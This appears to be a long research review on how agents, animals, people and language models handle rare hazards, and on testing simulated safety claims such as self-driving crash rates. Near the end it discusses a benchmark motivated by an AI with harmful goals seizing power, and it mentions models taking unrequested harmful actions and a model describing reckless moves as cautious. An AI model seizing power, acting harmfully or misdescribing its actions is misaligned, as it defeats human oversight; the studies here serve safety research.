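*Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compared eight mice with simulated agents in the same maze. The mice crossed a hexagonal arena full of obstacles to reach water while a robot pursued them. The robot drove towards a mouse when one was in view and otherwise searched hidden parts of the arena at random. A mouse that came too close got a blast of air.

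The agents used TDMPC-2, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan a few steps ahead. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, and being captured gave a penalty of 1. Like the mice, the agents could detect the robot only when it was in view.

The mice reached the goal without capture in 86% of runs and the agents in about 80%. The mice visited 77% of the arena, and about 70% of their paths ran close to the walls, while the agents visited only 21.3% of it and never followed the walls. In 27.7% of runs the mice waited near the entrance, moving less than a tenth of the arena's width in the first six steps. The agents never waited, and they finished in about 7 steps on average, half as many as the mice. Han and colleagues conclude that the agents lack an instinct for self-preservation and readily risk "death" for small gains in efficiency.

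### What a capture cost the agents

The agents' rewards explain much of this behaviour. The penalty for capture was as large as the reward for reaching the goal, because Han and colleagues regarded both the water and the air blast as mild stimuli. With these values, a risk-neutral agent should prefer any route with a capture probability below 50% to staying at the entrance and receiving nothing. A 20% chance of capture is well below that limit.

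Discounting also gives the agent a reason to finish quickly. Suppose γ is 0.95, success earns a reward of 1, capture carries a penalty of 1, every failed run ends in capture, and the reward or penalty arrives on the average final step. The agents' behaviour then has an expected return of 0.95^7.09 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.42, compared with 0.95^14.04 × (0.86 − 0.14) = 0.35 for the mice's, so the faster, riskier behaviour is better. At γ = 0.99 the order reverses, with 0.56 for the agents' behaviour and 0.63 for the mice's. Raising the penalty for capture to about 2 would also reverse the order at γ = 0.95. These figures are rough, but they show that an ordinary choice of discount factor could be enough to make an agent look reckless here.

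The team first tried to fix the problem by changing the replay buffer. They named the new version the Trauma-Inspired Safety Buffer, after the strong memories animals form of threats. Whenever the program draws a capture from the buffer, it multiplies the penalty by 200. In short experiments, the team also filled half of each training batch with bad experiences, but the longer experiments relied mainly on the larger penalty.

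A penalty of 1 that always counts as 200 in memory has the same effect on the learning rule as a penalty of 200. If waiting at the entrance carries no penalty, a risk-neutral agent should now leave only when its chance of capture is below about 0.5%. With this change, the agents tried more varied routes and followed the walls more often.

Lack of experience probably does not explain the agents' earlier behaviour, because captures were common. If most failures were captures, the agents were still captured in roughly one of every five runs at the end of training. The team also tried prioritised replay, a standard method that replays the most informative experiences more often. It sped up learning but hardly changed how the agents behaved. The agents seem to have accepted a danger that their designers had penalised only lightly.

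The price does not explain everything, though. Even with the penalty multiplied by 200, the agents still did not wait at the entrance.

### A penalty for states where the choice matters

To produce waiting, Han and colleagues changed the learning target to

y = r + γ · [Q(s′, a*) − k · Var Q(s′, a)]

where a* is the action that the policy picks in the next state s′. The variance is taken over the Q-values of a grid of possible actions in that state, and k sets the size of the penalty. In the maze, this variance rose sharply when the robot appeared or came closer, so the penalty discourages the agent from entering such states.

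This penalty measures how much the average outcomes of different actions differ, whereas the usual variance penalty measures how widely the outcomes of one action vary. If one action always gives a reward of 10 and the other always gives 0, the variance is 25 although neither outcome is uncertain. The variance is 0, and the agent receives no penalty, if every action carries the same 1% chance of losing 200 and the actions are otherwise alike. The method suits a maze where danger makes the choice of next move important, but it would not help against a hazard that all the available actions share.

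Agents with both changes waited in about 32.4% of runs and took 13.89 steps on average, compared with 14.04 for the mice. The overlap between the areas visited by the agents and by the mice rose from 20.9% to 86.1%. This overlap counts only whether both went to a place, not how often. Mice also explore for reasons other than fear, so covering more of the arena is weak evidence of caution. All three figures measure resemblance to mice, and an agent could copy a mouse's habits without avoiding more captures.

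The mice also learned faster. They kept avoiding the robot after a single air blast, while the agents needed several. Han and colleagues attribute this to evolution. That is plausible, but evolution could have given mice a strong expectation of predators, a strong aversion to them, or both.

### Expecting a hazard or disliking it

*Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* (Shen and Dayan, 2025) describes a model with separate settings for expectation and aversion, fitted to another team's recordings of 26 mice that could freely approach an unfamiliar, harmless object. At first, all the mice approached cautiously, with their tails behind them. Twelve "brave" mice later approached confidently, then visited less. Five "intermediate" mice kept up their confident visits, and nine "timid" mice never became confident.

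In the model, a mouse near the object expects that a predator might detect it, and the danger grows the longer it stays. The chance of detection on step τ is

h(τ) = h(τ − 1) + (1 − h(τ − 1)) · θ(τ)

where θ(τ) is the extra danger that comes with that step. If θ is 0.28 on the second step and 0.30 on the third, the chance of detection is 0.28 on the second step and about 0.50 on the third. The mouse starts with an estimate of each θ and a degree of certainty about it, and lowers the estimates after each visit without an attack. Aversion enters separately, as CVaR over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. A bonus for exploring gives the mouse a reason to approach at all.

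The model accounted for the timid mice's behavior with a steeply rising danger, firm beliefs and strong aversion. Because these mice made only short visits, they never found out that longer ones were safe. This resembles the hot stove effect, except that it started without a bad experience.

However, Shen and Dayan could not tell expectation and aversion apart, because the model fitted the same mouse's behaviour about equally well with a high expectation of danger and mild aversion as with a lower expectation and stronger aversion.

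The example gamble shows how this can happen. CVaR over the worst fraction c of outcomes multiplies the accident's probability p by 1/c, as long as p is smaller than c. Consider three agents:

| Believed probability p | Worst fraction c | Effective probability p/c | Largest accepted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 (risk-neutral) | 0.02 | 49 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 49 |
| 0.004 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 49 |

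All three refuse the gamble at L = 50 and accept it at L = 40. An experimenter can infer only the ratio p/c from their choices, however many values of L the experimenter tries.

Shen and Dayan could reproduce the whole range of behaviour with risk-neutral mice that differed in their beliefs about the hazard, but not with mice that shared the same beliefs and differed only in aversion. The recordings therefore support differences in belief and do not require differences in aversion. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the beliefs have six adjustable numbers and aversion has only one.

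A second group of nine mice met a familiar object in a new setting, and eight of them behaved like the brave mice. In the model, this group had a lower expectation of danger than the brave mice that had met an unfamiliar object, as one would expect, but also less aversion. If aversion is a lasting trait, knowing the object should not reduce it, so part of what the model labels aversion is probably belief about danger.

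An experimenter cannot read an animal's estimate of how likely a hazard is. The closest substitute is to expose the animal to the hazard at a known rate until its estimate should be nearly accurate, then measure how cautious it still is.

### Rats and very long delays

*Specific Sensitivity to Rare and Extreme Events* describes an experiment with outcomes much rarer than those in most animal studies. Twenty rats chose among four holes, each of which gave sugar pellets on some trials and imposed a delay on others. Two holes gave delays of 6, 12 or 15 seconds. The other two gave delays of 3, 9 or 36 seconds and, very rarely, 240 seconds. The pellet amounts followed a similar design, and one hole in each pair rarely gave a prize of 80 pellets.

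Thirteen of the rats avoided the 240-second delay almost completely but only sometimes pursued the 80-pellet prize. A standard Q-learning model fitted most of the rats poorly. Adding separate weights for options that could produce an extreme gain or loss improved the fit, and the researchers suggest that rats process such outcomes separately from ordinary ones.

Rats could avoid the 240-second delay by accepting slightly longer ordinary delays. With the experiment's ordinary probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, punishments averaged 9.3 seconds at the holes without the extreme delay and 8.7 seconds at the others. Accepting the extra 0.6 seconds shortens the average delay overall if more than about one punishment in 375 would otherwise be the long one. Even a risk-neutral rat might therefore have avoided the holes with the extreme delay, so avoiding them is weak evidence of a special sensitivity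 to extremes.

One reviewer objected that the experiment could not isolate the effect of rare, extreme outcomes. Every hole with a 240-second delay also had the fairly common 36-second delay and more variable delays overall, so the rats might have been avoiding the 36-second delay or the variability instead. The design also combined rarity with size, so it is impossible to tell which mattered.

The researchers replied that the moderately rare outcomes were too small to change which option was better, and that early results with people showed the same pattern without those outcomes. The reviewer still objected after the revision. Although the moderate outcomes don't change which option is better, a rat might still dislike 36-second delays. The human results, if they hold up, would address the moderate outcomes but would not separate the effects of rarity and size. A direct test would offer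 rats a hole with the 36-second delay but not the 240-second one. If they avoided it just as strongly, the extreme delay would not be the reason.

A more basic doubt is whether the rats were avoiding the extreme delay or choosing holes they already preferred. During training, the researchers recorded which holes each rat preferred, then assigned the two options without the extreme delay to its two favourite holes. Many of the rats later made about 90% of their choices at those holes. The researchers point out that the rats changed their choices by a median of about 35% between training and testing. That rules out a fixed habit, but the rats could still have preferred certain holes. The same doubt applies to the extra weight in the fitted model, because a dislike of the two least preferred holes would look like a dislike of extreme losses.

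### Why people underweight rare events

People who learn about a gamble by trying it often behave as if rare outcomes were rarer than they are. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, tested this with 110 people, each of whom made 100 choices in one of four tasks. In two of the tasks, the alternative to the gamble always paid 0. After each choice, participants saw what both options had paid, so anyone who avoided the gamble after a bad result (the hot stove effect) still saw its later results.

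One gamble paid 1 with probability 0.9 and lost 10 otherwise, for an average of −0.1. People took it 71% of the time. Another gamble lost 1 with probability 0.9 and paid 10 otherwise, for an average of +0.1, and people took it only 28% of the time. They would look risk-seeking in the first gamble and risk-averse in the second, but giving too little weight to the rare outcome explains both results.

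According to the small-samples account, people base each choice on a few past outcomes instead of all of them. Suppose somebody recalls three outcomes at random and picks the option with the better average. If an event happens 10% of the time, the chance that none of the three outcomes includes it is 0.9³, or about 73%. That person would take the losing gamble 73% of the time and the winning one 27% of the time, very close to what people did. A sample of three is therefore enough to produce the effect, though the match does not prove that people use exactly three.

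The same habit would be dangerous with a rarer hazard. In the example gamble, 97% of samples of three contain no accident, so this person would take the gamble 97% of the time, whether L was 50 or 200. They may have seen many accidents, but they make most of their choices without drawing on them. In an agent, this would count as misestimating the danger, although the person might be able to state the true odds if asked.

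According to the recency account, people rely mainly on the latest outcomes, as a Q-learning agent with a high constant learning rate does. This would also make them underweight rare events, but they would react most strongly right after one. In the first task, people were less likely to repeat the gamble just after losing 10 (67%) than just after a gain (78%). But they took it most often three trials after the loss, and then became more cautious over many trials.

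Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev had already found this "wavy" pattern, with the greatest sensitivity about 12 to 15 trials after the rare event. Their explanation is that people search for patterns by recalling past moments that resemble the present one. Few moments are similar enough, so the sample is small and usually contains no rare event. This version of the small-samples account fits the delayed reaction better than recency does.

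When people read the odds instead of learning them from outcomes, they tend to overweight rare events, as prospect theory describes. The reviewer of the rat study notes that people who learn from experience underweight rare outcomes but overweight extreme ones, so they could underweight or overweight an outcome that is both rare and extreme. A designer who wants an agent to treat risk as people do therefore has to specify how those people learned about the risk.

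### Popping balloons

Psychologists use the Balloon Analogue Risk Task to measure impulsiveness. A person inflates a virtual balloon and earns more points the larger it gets, but earns none for that balloon if it pops. In *Strategies and Representations Developed by Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Liu, Smith and Borisyuk (2025) used PPO to train agents on several versions of the task. The agents' networks included a recurrent layer, which carries information from one step to the next.

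Some agents explored cautiously, inflating each balloon a little further than the last. Others alternated between two typical inflation times, which was quicker but less precise. Liu and colleagues found similar strategies in some neurosurgical patients who did the task. The researchers also found that the cautious agents' networks tended to have more units that responded to the results of recent balloons.

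*Low-dimensional factorized neural computations underlie risk-adaptive choices* reports on 400 agents with a similar network, in three types distinguished by their network activity (227, 113 and 60 agents). The agents inflated balloons in blocks of 50. The balloons' average maximum size was constant within a block but changed between blocks. Some agents also received a punishment when a balloon popped.

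The punishment for popping a balloon can by itself make an agent look more cautious. Suppose the balloons' maximum sizes average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the reward equals the size at which the agent stops. A risk-neutral agent that knows these numbers should stop at about 0.42 and pop about one balloon in 18. If a pop also carries a penalty of 1, the agent should stop at about 0.39 and pop about one in 70. The number of pops falls by about three quarters, although the agent is risk-neutral in both cases.

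The task also shows a limit of testing frozen policies. An agent starting a new block does not know how large the balloons can get, so a pop gives it useful information. A recurrent network can learn to explore this way and keep doing so after the experimenter switches off learning and random actions. To separate exploration from accepted risk, an experimenter should compare pops early in a block, when the maximum size is uncertain, with pops near the end.

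### Language models that learn within a prompt

A language model can also change its choices as results accumulate in its prompt, even though its parameters stay fixed. Researchers usually study its risk-taking by describing a task in words and asking for a choice. The model has not been trained on that task, and the points it earns are only text. A bad choice may show that the model misread the text or calculated poorly, but it does not show what a reinforcement learning agent would do after training on the same payoffs.

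Han and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4 the maze as images with a text description. The model moved into the arena without an apparent strategy while describing its movement as cautious, and it reacted to the robot only once the robot came into view. The team ran few trials because of the cost, but this mismatch is still a good reason to measure a model's attitude to risk by its actions rather than its explanations.

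Horowitz and Plonsky gave their four tasks to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two inexpensive models from 2024. Each task had one version in which earlier choices and results remained in the conversation, and another in which each new prompt also listed the full history. They ran 40 copies of each model in each version of each task. The table compares the models' choices with those of people and of three simple rules.

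| Decision-maker | Takes the gamble with a rare loss (average −0.1) | Takes the gamble with a rare gain (average +0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, exact averages | 0% | 100% |
| Average of three random outcomes | 73% | 27% |
| Last outcome only | 90% | 10% |
| People | 71% | 28% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, conversation | 85% | 14% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, full history | 74% | 16% |
| GPT-4o mini, conversation | 82% | 49% |
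| GPT-4o mini, full history | 90% | 33% |

By these totals, the models resemble people, and Gemini with the full history comes close in the first task. But the order of their choices shows that they decide differently. After a large loss, the models nearly always avoided the gamble on the next trial but returned to it on the one after, whereas people grew cautious slowly. Across all four tasks, a rule that picks whichever option paid more on the last trial matched between 78% and 91% of the models' choices, compared with 67% of people's.

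The full history contained everything the models needed to calculate the averages, but they usually did not use it for that. As with people, the information had little effect on their choices. The groups made different mistakes, which an experimenter would miss by looking only at how often each group gambled.

### Described odds and recorded histories

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested 20 language models and 360 people on three pairs of gambles, such as a choice between 7 with probability 0.10 and 4 with probability 0.20. They presented each pair either as stated odds or as histories of 20 or 100 past payoffs. They also varied the order of the options, the framing as gains or losses, and the kind of explanation they asked for. This gave 324 questions, which each model answered ten times.

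Among the leading models, the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made choices that closely followed expected value, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. The correlation was below 0.5 for the conversational models, which were also much more sensitive to framing and the order of the options. The correlation for people was only 0.14, but Ge and colleagues had chosen gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value.

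The conversational models moved much further from expected value when they were given histories instead of odds. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 changed little, but most of the smaller, openly available reasoning models changed a lot. The models never chose which option to try next, so exploration cannot explain their answers.

The study does not test rare hazards, because its lowest stated probability was 0.10. A history of 20 payoffs from the example gamble would contain no accident 82% of the time. In those cases, even a model that averaged the payoffs perfectly would accept the gamble at L = 200.

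Ge and colleagues also fitted a prospect-theory model to the choices, but its parameter estimates are uncertain. For people who read the stated odds, the 95% interval for the probability-weighting parameter runs from 0.03 to 1.96, so the fit is compatible with either overweighting small probabilities (values below 1) or underweighting them (values above 1).

### What reinforcement learning adds to a language model

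Reasoning models usually go through reinforcement learning during training, which might explain why they follow expected value. Ge and colleagues tested this explanation with the Olmo 3 family, whose developers released copies from successive training stages. The first stage trains the model to imitate worked examples, the next uses preferences between answers, and the last uses reinforcement learning.

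Ge and colleagues found that the preference or reinforcement learning stage had no systematic effect. When the odds were stated, the reasoning versions already followed expected value closely after the imitation stage. The researchers therefore suggest that this first stage may be the main source of the difference between reasoning and conversational models. When the models were given histories, the smaller reasoning model's choices became much more consistent after the preference stage, but the larger one's were already consistent before it.

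This evidence comes from one family of models, which were trained for general reasoning, not for gambling. A researcher could instead train a language model directly on gambles, for instance to make it risk-averse at low stakes. The researcher would then know which rewards had shaped the model's choices and could vary the probability and size of the loss during training, as with any other agent.

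Evaluators such as the UK AI Security Institute also test language models on simulated tasks that are closer to real use. If a model takes an unrequested harmful action in one of these tasks, the evaluator can look for the reason by varying the information the model is given about the harm and what it gains from the action.

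## Judging whether a simulated result holds in the real world

A study of simulated hazards may claim that a learning mechanism exists, that one training method is safer than another, or that a system will have a given accident rate in use. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before, because more of it depends on facts outside the simulator.

One well-controlled environment can be enough to show that a mechanism exists, because researchers only have to rule out other causes inside the simulator. For example, the hot stove effect appears with payoffs of +1 and −1, and the demonstration is valid even though these payoffs don't represent a real gamble.

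A comparison between methods also has to hold outside it. The accident rate in use depends on three factors:

accidents per day = opportunities per day × hazardous-choice rate × p

If two agents face the same opportunities and the same hazard, the one that gambles half as often has half as many accidents on average, whether the chance that a gamble causes an accident is 0.01 or 0.03. So a simulator that gets this chance wrong can still rank two methods correctly.

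If two agents take different risks, a simulator with the wrong accident probabilities can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose agent A accepts hazard X on 40% of opportunities and hazard Y on 10%, while agent B accepts X on 10% and Y on 40%. In the simulator, X causes an accident with probability 0.01 and Y with probability 0.002. Over 1,000 opportunities of each kind, A has 4.2 accidents on average and B has 1.8. If the real probability for Y is 0.02 and the probability for X is unchanged, A has 6 and B has 9, which reverses the ranking.

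A study needs all three factors to predict an accident rate. If each could be wrong by a factor of two, the prediction could be wrong by a factor of eight.

### When the designer's numbers are wrong

With L = 50, the expected value of the example gamble is 1 − 51p. An agent trained in a simulator where p is 0.01 learns to take the gamble, which is worth +0.49 there. If the real p is 0.03, the gamble is worth −0.53, but the agent keeps taking it, and no test inside the simulator can reveal the mistake.

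The gamble has a positive expected return only if the probability of an accident is below 1/51, or about 1.96%, so the designer has to know whether the real probability is below this value. Three accidents in 300 recorded tries do not settle this, because the 95% interval, from 0.2% to 2.9%, includes 1.96%. Ten accidents in 1,000 tries give an interval from 0.5% to 1.8%, which supports taking the gamble.

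Without such records, a designer who considers 0.01 and 0.03 equally likely can pick one of them at random for each simulated episode. The average probability is then 0.02 and the gamble is worth −0.02, so a risk-neutral agent that cannot observe which value applies should refuse it. The study can also report the agent's behaviour over a range of p and L, so that readers with better estimates can find the result that applies to them.

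### What the simulator leaves out or gets wrong

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues note that, for most practical problems, the model of states, actions and rewards does not fully capture the real world. A hazard missing from the simulator can make a cautious agent dangerous. Suppose the safe action in the example gamble really carries a 2% chance of the same loss of 50. An agent that always refuses the gamble would have no accidents in the simulator, but in real use it would have twice as many as an agent that always accepts. Accident and near-miss records from similar systems can help find such gaps, as can a list of hazards from people who did not build the simulator.

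Resets can understate the harm of an accident. A simulator restarts at once, whereas a broken robot may be out of use for weeks. Suppose a robot normally earns 1 per step and a repair takes 200 steps. An accident with a penalty of 50 then loses 250 in total, because the robot also misses 200 steps of reward, and the gamble's expected value falls from +0.49 to −1.51. If the reset skips the repair, the agent never experiences that extra loss. The error is larger if ending the episode also spares the agent later penalties. And because every reset restores a healthy robot, the agent gets no practice at driving with a damaged wheel.

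Training also favours strategies that benefit from the simulator's mistakes. Suppose 100 strategies have the same true return, and the simulator misjudges each one by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The strategy with the highest simulated return will look about 2.5 better than it is.

A simulator error can hide a hazard completely. Some physics simulators check for contact only at fixed intervals. At 60 checks per second, a robot moving at 10 metres per second travels about 17 centimetres between checks, so it can pass through a wall 10 centimetres thick. An agent that learns to rush through obstacles this way seems to have found a safe route. The experimenter can rerun the frozen policy with shorter intervals, or in a second simulator with different errors, to see whether collisions appear.

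The last problem is that the agent may meet states after deployment that were rare or absent in training. Suppose a delivery robot takes a hazardous shortcut on 1% of opportunities in clear weather and 80% in fog. If fog covers 1% of simulated opportunities, the overall rate in simulation is 1.8%. If it covers 10% of real opportunities, the real rate is 8.9%. An experimenter who recorded the two conditions separately can correct the overall rate by reweighting them with real weather data. If the simulator has no fog, the rate in fog is unknown, so the experimenter can't make this correction.

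### Black swans without a changing world

A black swan is a rare event with extreme consequences. In *A Hypothesis on Black Swan in Unchanging Environments*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) argue that black swans can occur even when the environment stays the same, if people misjudge both the probability and the reward. They define this kind of black swan as a state and action that people believe is impossible but that has a small probability of occurring, and whose reward people overestimate. Research on forecasting black swans usually assumes that they arise because the environment changes.

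The comparison is between the real environment and a distorted copy, in which functions from prospect theory change each probability P to w(P) and each reward R to u(R). Someone who plans perfectly in the distorted copy may still choose badly in the real environment.

Their example is an insurance policy that costs 15 and covers a 1% chance of losing 1,000. The expected loss without insurance is only 10, yet most people would pay the 15. Under Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, the uninsured risk has a value of about −39 and the premium about −24, which also favors buying. The example shows that distorted perception can change a choice, but here the buyer exaggerates a rare loss, whereas black swans in this account come from treating one as impossible.

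According to Lee and colleagues, distortion does not change the best policy when the decision lasts one step, because u keeps rewards in the same order. This result does not cover the example gamble, because its reward is random. They also find no change when the environment has only two states, because w keeps probabilities in the same order. That reasoning seems to require actions that differ only in their chance of reaching the better state. If the actions also differ in immediate reward, a misjudged probability can still reverse the choice.

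In larger environments, the distortion can cause a loss that better learning won't remove. The main theorem gives a lower bound on this loss that holds even when the agent has no estimation error. The bound depends on how badly people misjudge the reward, how many events they misjudge this way, and the probability of the least likely one.

The paper's main real-world example is Lehman Brothers, the bank that collapsed in 2008. The paper argues that only investors' perception changed during the bank's last 72 hours. The example is weaker than the paper suggests, because the billions of dollars in losses Lehman had reported that summer were a warning sign.

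The idea applies to simulators because a designer builds the environment they believe in. If the designer thinks the loss in the example gamble is impossible and sets p to 0, a fully trained agent will always take the gamble, whatever its risk criterion. The agent takes the hazardous action because the designer misestimated the danger.

### How many miles without a death

One way to avoid these problems is to test the system in the real world, but rare harms make this very slow. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. If R is the probability of completing a mile without a death and C is the required confidence, the number of death-free miles is

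n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car's rate is no higher, the cars must travel about 275 million miles without a death. This distance comes from setting the 3/n bound equal to the human rate and solving for n. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover it. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

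Measuring the rate precisely, or proving an improvement, takes many more miles. The table gives the miles needed for 95% confidence and, in the last row, also for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

| Aim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no worse than human drivers', with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
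| Show a 20% improvement on human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this and similar calculations rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This does not affect the 275 million figure, which comes from the exact probability of no deaths. It also matters little for the larger figures, because 11 billion miles at the improved rate would include about 99 deaths, enough for the normal approximation to work.

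In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a co-author of a reply to Kalra and Paddock makes the stronger criticism that test mileage should be judged by how much it adds to existing confidence, since nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions first. Suppose engineers think there is a 90% chance that a car's fatality rate is 0.2 per 100 million miles and a 10% chance that it is 2. After 100 million miles without a death, the chance of the higher rate falls to 1.8%.

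This reasoning requires fewer miles, but its result depends heavily on the starting confidence. If the 90% came from a simulator that omitted an important hazard, the calculation has no sound basis. The calculation also assumes that driving conditions and the car's software stay the same. After a major update, some of the earlier miles may no longer be relevant.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock cited 1.3 million miles for Google's fleet. Waymo, the driverless taxi company that grew out of Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. This is close to the 275-million-mile threshold, but Waymo's published comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, so it cannot show whether the fatality rate meets the standard. The national death rate also covers motorways, which Waymo's human benchmarks exclude.

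For more frequent harms, the evidence is already strong. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. The upper 95% confidence limit for 3 observed crashes is about 9, still far below 58. Waymo calculated the reduction itself, but from crash reports that US regulators require. If it could not obtain the police report in time, it is unknown whether a crash belongs in this category, so the true number may be higher.

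### Speeding up the test

Accelerated testing makes dangerous situations more frequent, then uses importance sampling to correct for the change. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained simulated traffic to create danger for a self-driving car. Most vehicles behaved normally most of the time. At selected moments, one of them had a learned probability of making an adversarial move, such as cutting in front of the car.

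The weight is again the true probability divided by the simulated one, but here both probabilities are for the whole sequence of traffic movements in a test. If drivers normally cut in at a certain moment with probability 0.001 and the test raises this to 0.1, a crash that follows counts as 0.01 of a crash. A crash that follows two such cut-ins counts as 0.0001 of a crash.

Rare events were also a problem for the traffic controller, because a crash was impossible in nearly all the moments it trained on. The team removed those moments, which made up 99.3% of all steps in one experiment, and joined the remaining ones together. Trained on the shortened data, the controller learned to cause crashes, while the same algorithm made no progress on the full data.

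In a simulated two-lane highway test, the car crashed in 0.32% of accelerated runs, compared with about one in six million runs in normal traffic. Feng and colleagues needed about 91,000 accelerated runs to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, compared with 190 million normal runs. Crashes became about 20,000 times more frequent, but the number of runs needed fell only about 2,100-fold, because the weights vary and a few crashes can dominate the average.

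The controller's training data also affected the estimate. When the controller learned from data produced by its own changing behaviour, it caused more crashes as training went on, but the weighted crash rate came out too low. A test that produces many crashes can therefore still underestimate a car's real crash rate. Training on data from a fixed behaviour removed this error.

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the average matches the result in their model of normal traffic. They checked this against 234 million simulated runs in that model, but not against real crashes. If real drivers cut in three times as often as the model assumes, the estimated rate of crashes caused that way will be about a third of the real rate, however many tests the researchers run. A manoeuvre that the model treats as impossible gets a weight of zero, so any crashes it causes add nothing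 to the estimate.

The model covers the movements of other vehicles and the shape of the road, two of the six groups of conditions in a standard description of driving scenarios. It does not yet include weather, road signs, temporary changes such as roadworks, or digital information. The method speeds up the search for known dangers in the model, but it cannot find dangers missing from it.

### Using a few real trials

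The same team also tested a real Lincoln sedan, which drove around two physical test tracks while its software responded to simulated vehicles. The crash-rate estimates reached the 30% precision target after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million in normal traffic. The tests included the real car's steering and braking, which a pure simulation might get wrong. But because the traffic was virtual, the tests could not fully check how well the car's sensors detect other vehicles, and the estimates still depended on the traffic model.

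Real trials can also correct a simulated estimate directly. In a statistical method called prediction-powered inference, the experimenter runs many simulated trials and repeats a small random sample of the situations in reality. The estimate is

simulated average + average of (real result − simulated result)

where the second average uses only the situations tested both ways.

Suppose an agent makes the hazardous choice in 50% of 100,000 simulated situations. The experimenter repeats 100 of them with a real robot. In eight of these, the agent makes the hazardous choice only in reality, and in two, only in the simulator. The correction is therefore +6 percentage points, which raises the estimate to 56%, with a margin of error of about 6 points. With real trials alone, the experimenter would need about 250 to get the same margin.

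How much simulation improves on an estimate from real trials alone depends on how closely the simulator matches reality in individual situations. With a poor simulator, the differences between the two vary widely and the improvement is small. The real trials must also be a representative sample of the situations the system will meet.

This method works much better for choices than for rare accidents. A hundred real trials of a 1% hazard may well contain no accident. If the simulator also produces none in those situations, the correction is zero, even though the real accident rate may be several times the simulated one. A study can use paired trials to check the agent's choices and separate records to estimate the hazard's probability, p.

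### From small sums to enormous ones

Sometimes the real situation is too dangerous to test even once. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) studies such a case with a benchmark called RiskAverseOOD. An advanced AI system with harmful goals might try to seize power. If it were averse to risk, it might prefer a likely, modest payment for cooperating to a less likely but enormous gain from rebelling. Developers can afford to train risk aversion only with small sums, but they need it to hold when the stakes are enormous.

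The target is the exponential utility

u(x) = −exp(−0.01x)

where x is in dollars. Utility cannot rise above zero, so gains beyond about $1,000 add almost nothing. Starting from nothing, an agent with this utility would take a 90% chance of $1,000 over a 50% chance of any sum, however large. It would also take a 95% chance of the larger sum over the 90% chance of $1,000. Even perfect training would therefore protect people only while rebellion was less likely to succeed than payment was to arrive.

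The benchmark allows training on prizes of up to $100. Its final test goes 98 orders of magnitude beyond that, to amounts so large that the prompt includes an instruction to treat them as quantities of resources far beyond the present world economy.

Before training, Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, chose the safe option in about 2% of the final test's situations. Training it to imitate worked answers raised this to about 70%, with or without questions that had equally good options. Training on pairs of better and worse answers gave 52%, and adjusting the model's internal activity while it ran gave 39%. None of these methods is trial-and-error reinforcement learning, but the same problem arises in inferring real-world behavior from the results.

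Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in other sizes of Qwen and in two other model families. They conclude that risk aversion can carry over to extreme stakes, though "not yet consistently enough to serve as a reliable failsafe". Their caution is fair, because at a 70% safe rate, a system that met ten independent situations of this kind would make at least one unsafe choice 97% of the time. The experiment supports the claim that risk aversion can transfer between amounts in a written question. Because those amounts are hypothetical, it doesn't measure how often a system that controls real resources would choose safely.

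The form of the question also mattered. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) repeated three of the training methods on four newer models and compared them with character training, which trains a model to behave as if its prompt always contained a written description of a risk-averse character. They excluded the benchmark's format, a menu of options with numerical probabilities, from the character training.

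The team then changed the test by replacing numbers with words such as "likely", placing the decision inside a larger task, requiring an action through a software tool, or removing the menu. On the two Qwen models, the best character-trained versions made the target choice in 90% and 95% of cases on average, compared with 46% to 57% for the models trained on the benchmark's format. On the two Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better. The comparison also favours character training somewhat, because the team tried twelve descriptions and reported the best.

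Without the menu, models trained on the benchmark's format often answered in their training template and put their whole budget into the gamble. They had apparently learned part of the answer format along with the attitude to risk. After character training, the larger Gemma model instead answered without calculating and was too cautious on every question designed to test the exact degree of risk aversion.

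Dhoot and colleagues also found that, as a side effect, all four models developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards. A designer who checked only the safe-choice rate would have missed this. It could matter a great deal for an agent that acts over many steps, where harm is often delayed.

### A checklist for readers

Readers can use the table below to compare a study's claim with its evidence. The last column lists the claims that require each check.

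| Question | Evidence that would satisfy it | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Does the conclusion match the experiment? | The study states whether it claims a mechanism, a comparison or an accident rate, and its abstract claims no more | All |
| Why does the agent take the hazardous action? | A test of the frozen policy, the true value of each option, and the agent's own estimate of the average outcome | All |
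| Could chance explain the result? | Results for every seed, counts of hazardous choices, and an upper limit on the accident rate even when no accident occurred | All |
| Does the reward make accidents attractive or cheap? | The reason each episode ended, and a penalty that includes repairs and lost future reward | All |
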